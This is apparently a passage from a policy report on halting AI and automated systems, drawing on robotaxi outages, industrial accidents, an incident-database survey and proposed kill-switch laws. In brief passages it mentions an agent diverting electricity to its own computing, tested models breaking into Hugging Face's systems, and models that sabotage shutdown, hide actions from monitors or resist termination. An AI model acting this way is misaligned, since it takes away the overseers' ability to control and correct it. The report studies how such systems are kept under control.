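Waymo eventually paused the service. It directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. This took longer than stopping every car where it was, but it left the roads clear. The company has since planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests to staff. That should reduce the staff's workload in another power cut, but in a different emergency the cars could need help with something the update does not cover.

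Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, blamed Waymo's management of its operations rather than the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now require some proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could be much worse than the outage because it might damage roads and the mobile phone network and increase the number of ambulances and fire engines that need to get past.

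### The stoppage in Wuhan

Late on 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan and could not move. Police said a system failure was the cause, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Wuhan had over 1,000 of them, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet was affected.

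The police reported no injuries and said that passengers could leave safely. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some had stayed inside for nearly two hours. After the cars stopped, the police had to get the passengers off the road, although they were not part of the taxi company's system.

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" while they were still investigating the cause. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese news site a hundred days later, gives a more specific explanation. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's remote computers, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. Several drivers behind them could not stop in time and ran into them. The emergency buttons and phones in the cars did not bring effective help.

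If that explanation is right, the loss of communication both stopped the cars and prevented remote staff from restarting them. The tsunami at Fukushima similarly cut power to both normal cooling and much of its backup. A car that stops because it has lost contact needs an onboard system to take over, such as a simple program that can drive slowly to the next exit or lay-by. China has since drafted a national standard that requires cars to handle this situation themselves.

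Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. In July, 凤凰网 reported that most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. China's authorities had also suspended permission for robotaxis for several months, and restored it by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). A suspension this long is expensive for a company, but it endangered nobody because parked cars have no duties, whereas the two-hour halt on a busy road did endanger people.

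### Why these cases give no failure rate

Successful shutdowns on the ground and in the air get as little attention as uneventful recoveries from safe mode. All 11 reactors running at four Japanese plants shut down successfully when the 2011 earthquake struck. Eight kept enough cooling to avoid a meltdown, but the three that melted down are far better known. Three out of 11 is not a general failure rate, because the tsunami hit some plants harder than others.

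The day before the Lion Air 737 MAX crash in October 2018, another crew had the same problem with MCAS on the same aircraft. They used the cut-out switches, trimmed by hand and continued safely to Jakarta. Investigators examined that flight closely because the aircraft crashed on its next one. Without the crash, the successful halt might have been recorded only in a maintenance log, where the captain's entry did not mention the switches.

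French investigators also found about a dozen earlier flights on which similar Airbus aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews kept control.

Suppose operators halt machines 10,000 times and try to take over each time, and investigators report on every failed takeover but only one in 1,000 successful ones. If 99% of takeovers succeed, there will be 100 reports of failures and about 10 of successes. If only 90% succeed, there will be 1,000 reports of failures and 9 of successes. Most reports describe failures in both cases, so a reader with only a handful of reports cannot tell a fairly reliable system from a poor one.

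Published accounts may also omit important facts. Cruise's first public statements described the collision but left out the dragging, and Waymo gives the number of junctions its cars crossed but not how many cars got stuck.

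## What surveys of incidents and rules show about stopping AI systems

Perez tried to count how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that a nonprofit maintains. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents, and he set aside 80 of them to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each classified the other 1,400 without access to the other's answers.

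The models first classified each incident by whether an AI system was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system. If nothing had, they assessed whether a stop would have been possible and what was missing.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in the remaining 32.

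### What was missing

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. The other 632 were coded as cases where a stop was possible but absent, either because nobody had built the necessary technology or because nobody had the authority to make its owner use it.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing technology |
|---|---|---|---|
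| Informational | 236 | 50 | 17% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 10% |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 8% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 80% |

A risk score that misleads judges is a typical case of missing authority, because a court could stop using it. The cases of physical harm are more relevant to an agent that runs equipment, but 18 of the 51 that lacked technology involved chatbots, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. The 24 cases in which a system acting with little supervision caused physical harm are a better comparison, and 22 of them lacked technology.

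"Technology" here can mean a detection system as well as an off switch. In one of Perez's examples, a Tesla driver died in 2016 when the car, steered by Autopilot, drove under a lorry. The car had a brake pedal but no system that could distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and stop in time. A better switch would not have helped, because the difficulty in such cases lies in detection, the first of the four steps of a takeover.

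### How reliable the counts are

Like accident reports, the database rarely includes cases where an operator quietly switched off a faulty system. If there were one such unreported stop for every recorded incident, the share of cases without a stop would fall from 80% to 40%. The database includes near misses but does not label them, so nobody can use them to correct the figure.

The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Perez does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, such as when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a child. Yet he does count it as a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

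The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases. They would have agreed on roughly 63% by chance, because "nothing" was by far the most common answer. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.46. It had been 0.77 in the last trial of the coding rules, so the rules worked less well on the full set than on the trial sample. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and changed five. The main result still holds up fairly well, since 82.6% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically had no stop.

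Judging stops that never happened was harder. The models agreed on only 60% of these judgements (kappa 0.32), with only a summary and up to eight reports of each incident to work from. If a company could have switched off its own system but no law required it to, one model might class the stop as available but unused, while another might class the authority to require it as missing. The models split this way on 273 of the 972 cases. The coding classed no stop as impossible in principle, but that doesn't show that any would have come in time.

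The finding about missing authority depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of legal authority, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Reclassifying all 249 as missing technology would cut missing authority's share of the 632 cases from 80% to 41%.

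The rule matters much less for physical harms. At least 20 of the 51 physical cases classified as lacking technology would have to be misclassified before missing authority became the more common gap. But Perez had not planned this comparison, and he has no figure for how often the two models agreed on whether authority or technology was missing.

People stopped 32% of the systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, compared with 18% of ordinary tools. The difference may exist because regulators watch robotaxis more closely than chatbots, or because autonomous systems are more dangerous, but the data cannot show which. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that appeared to resist a stop. The counts also cannot be used to estimate the chance that a takeover succeeds, because they record whether a system stopped but not who did its work afterwards.

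### When stopping leaves a danger behind

Stopping a process plant abruptly can be dangerous, so the plant has an automatic shutdown system. As Perez describes, this system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it takes the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers commonly design the system so that losing power or a signal also starts the shutdown.

This successor can itself be attacked. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later called Triton, that attackers had written to reprogram the shutdown controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that can reach a plant's shutdown controllers over a network could disable them in the same way, so designers should keep them out of its reach.

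People can also fail to start a shutdown. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms in the control room indicated high pressure. The operators blamed a familiar problem with condensed water, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Its release killed four workers. The person who sees the danger may lack permission to act. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

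A machine that has stopped moving may still need to keep running for safety. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept under pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following railway instructions. Air leaked from the brakes and the train rolled into the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down the burning engine was reasonable, but nobody provided another way to keep the air brakes under pressure. Regulators responded with rules for securing parked trains.

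In Perez's desalination scenario, an agent that allocates electricity diverts it to its own computing, and the plants that supply most of a country's drinking water shut down. Halting the agent is right and ends the diversion, but the plants still take days to recover. The scenario is hypothetical, though a bloom of bacteria did shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in September 2026.

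Suppose desalination normally supplies 80% of a region's water, the reservoirs hold two days' normal use, and the plants take six days to restart. Over those six days, other sources provide 1.2 days' worth of water and the reservoirs another 2. That makes 3.2 days' worth for six days, so people must cut their use to about 53% of normal. A water company can manage this if it has planned the rationing and can run its pumps and valves without the agent.

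### Fallbacks that do not depend on AI

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services running at a minimum level during an AI interruption. Rules for each sector would define that minimum, such as enough service to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. US rules on emergency planning for health records, electricity and banking already set recovery targets, but Perez says none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

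He would also require equipment run by an agent to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password or training. This suits an overheating oven better than a refinery, where the control would have to start an orderly shutdown instead of cutting the power, and it would not help on an uncrewed probe.

Two further measures limit the lasting damage when an agent is stopped late. The law could require a delay before selected actions become irreversible, so that a bank transfer waits before it settles and a deleted file stays recoverable. Institutions would also keep copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them, and test that they can restore the records from those copies.

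The minimum service is probably the most useful of these ideas and the hardest to maintain. A hospital that has let an agent schedule its operating theatres for ten years may have a written fallback plan but no staff who have ever scheduled them by hand. Regulators would have to require practice as well as plans, which would take staff time every year.

### What forty sets of rules require

Perez also examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, an international treaty, technical standards and company policies. He found binding requirements to stop an AI system or service in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law.

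Seven out of forty somewhat overstates the gap. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and about a dozen are voluntary and so could not have contained a binding requirement. But only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU's law, one of the Korean laws and Vietnam's. The other four provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a customer's licence.

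None of the forty sets out the order for stopping a system's parts. A software agent's language model usually runs on one company's servers, while the program that carries out its instructions runs on another's. The program can finish instructions it has already received after the model is stopped, and the model can start again elsewhere if only the program is stopped. Cutting the power may destroy logs that a successor needs. China's 2026 measures on human-like chatbots partly address the loss of logs by requiring a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the relevant records.

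Older safety laws deal more with the transition from running to stopped. The US aviation regulator's 2019 order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their flights. US workplace law allows for an operation that poses an imminent danger to close "in a safe and orderly manner". Perez's survey excludes rules for existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so it misses some of the laws most likely to cover an agent running physical equipment.

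### The EU's stop button and the UN's rules for cars

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to ensure that the person overseeing it can halt it "in a safe state". A separate article requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Public authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market or disabled, but those powers are not linked to the stop that Article 14 requires, and no authority can order anyone to use it.

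The Act does not define "safe state", so the supplier has to decide what it means for each system. A program that ranks job applications may only need to stop and keep its records. If a program controls a water network, the pumps must keep running after it stops, so the stop button is safe only if something else can run them. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as one way a supplier may make a system robust.

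These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle safety rules.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, is much more specific about how to stop. When the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally at least 10 seconds after the prompt. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared.

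At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels 361 metres during those 10 seconds and another 163 while braking. The automation therefore has to drive acceptably for about 19 seconds after it signals for help. That is a reasonable requirement if the car has reached the end of the motorway or lost one sensor. The regulation allows the manoeuvre to start at once after a severe failure, but if the driving program is misbehaving, the car still needs a separate program to carry it out. The car may also stop in a traffic lane, a danger demonstrated by the robotaxis stranded in Wuhan.

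### When users lose a model overnight

In June 2026, the users of two AI models lost access to them with almost no warning. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Only a small group of computer-security teams and infrastructure companies could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, citing national security and a method of bypassing the safeguards.

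Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including users the order did not cover. Similarly, the cut-out switches on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 disabled the pilots' electric trim along with the faulty program. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. Many users could also switch to another model, and Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities. Security teams using Mythos 5 may have had more trouble, because it was available to them for work that the public version would not do. A withdrawal after two years of use would be much more disruptive, because many businesses would have to find and test a replacement at the same time.

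Perez cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who warns in *Governing AI Agents* that shutting down an agent may be "costly or impractical" where the stakes are high. Kolt lists termination as one way to enforce rules on agents and notes that some agents may resist it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US has no law designed for ordering a halt to a running AI system, and the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create such a law. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken into Hugging Face's systems. However, Anadolu Agency points out that the bill's emergency powers generally exclude incidents during testing.

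The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company operating them earns at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their models.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after an incident such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage without anyone intending it. The order would have to be proportionate. According to Anadolu Agency, a company might first have to limit access to the model, reduce its computing power or disable one of its abilities, and later suspend it or shut it down. The company would carry out the order itself,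 preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority to shut down an AI system that escapes control, because AI now takes actions as well as answering questions. Moran supports continued AI development but wants people to keep the ability to control what they build. Several AI safety advocacy groups have endorsed the bill. It went to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and Congress had not passed it by early October 2026.

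TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an ordered shutdown could disrupt businesses that rely on these models. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to decide, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A mistaken shutdown could last a week before the first review was complete, and longer if the company had to go to court.

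Perez identifies other weaknesses. The orders would go to the company that operates the model, not to the data centres or services an agent uses. The power applies only once an incident has occurred, which may be too late. An order would also have no expiry date or conditions for bringing the model back. He proposes that emergency orders lapse after a short period unless the authority shows they are still necessary.

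Under the bill, the Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move operations that depend on a model to a backup system or an earlier version, taking into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to weigh the same risk before a full shutdown, but the governor vetoed it.

An earlier version may be a good successor if the latest update introduced the fault, but not if both versions learned the same wrong goal or if customers have since given the newer model work that the older one cannot do. The Secretary could also decide not to require a backup. Even if the rules required one, the developer would probably not know which customers use the model to control pumps or power lines, so those customers would have to test beforehand whether the older version could run them.
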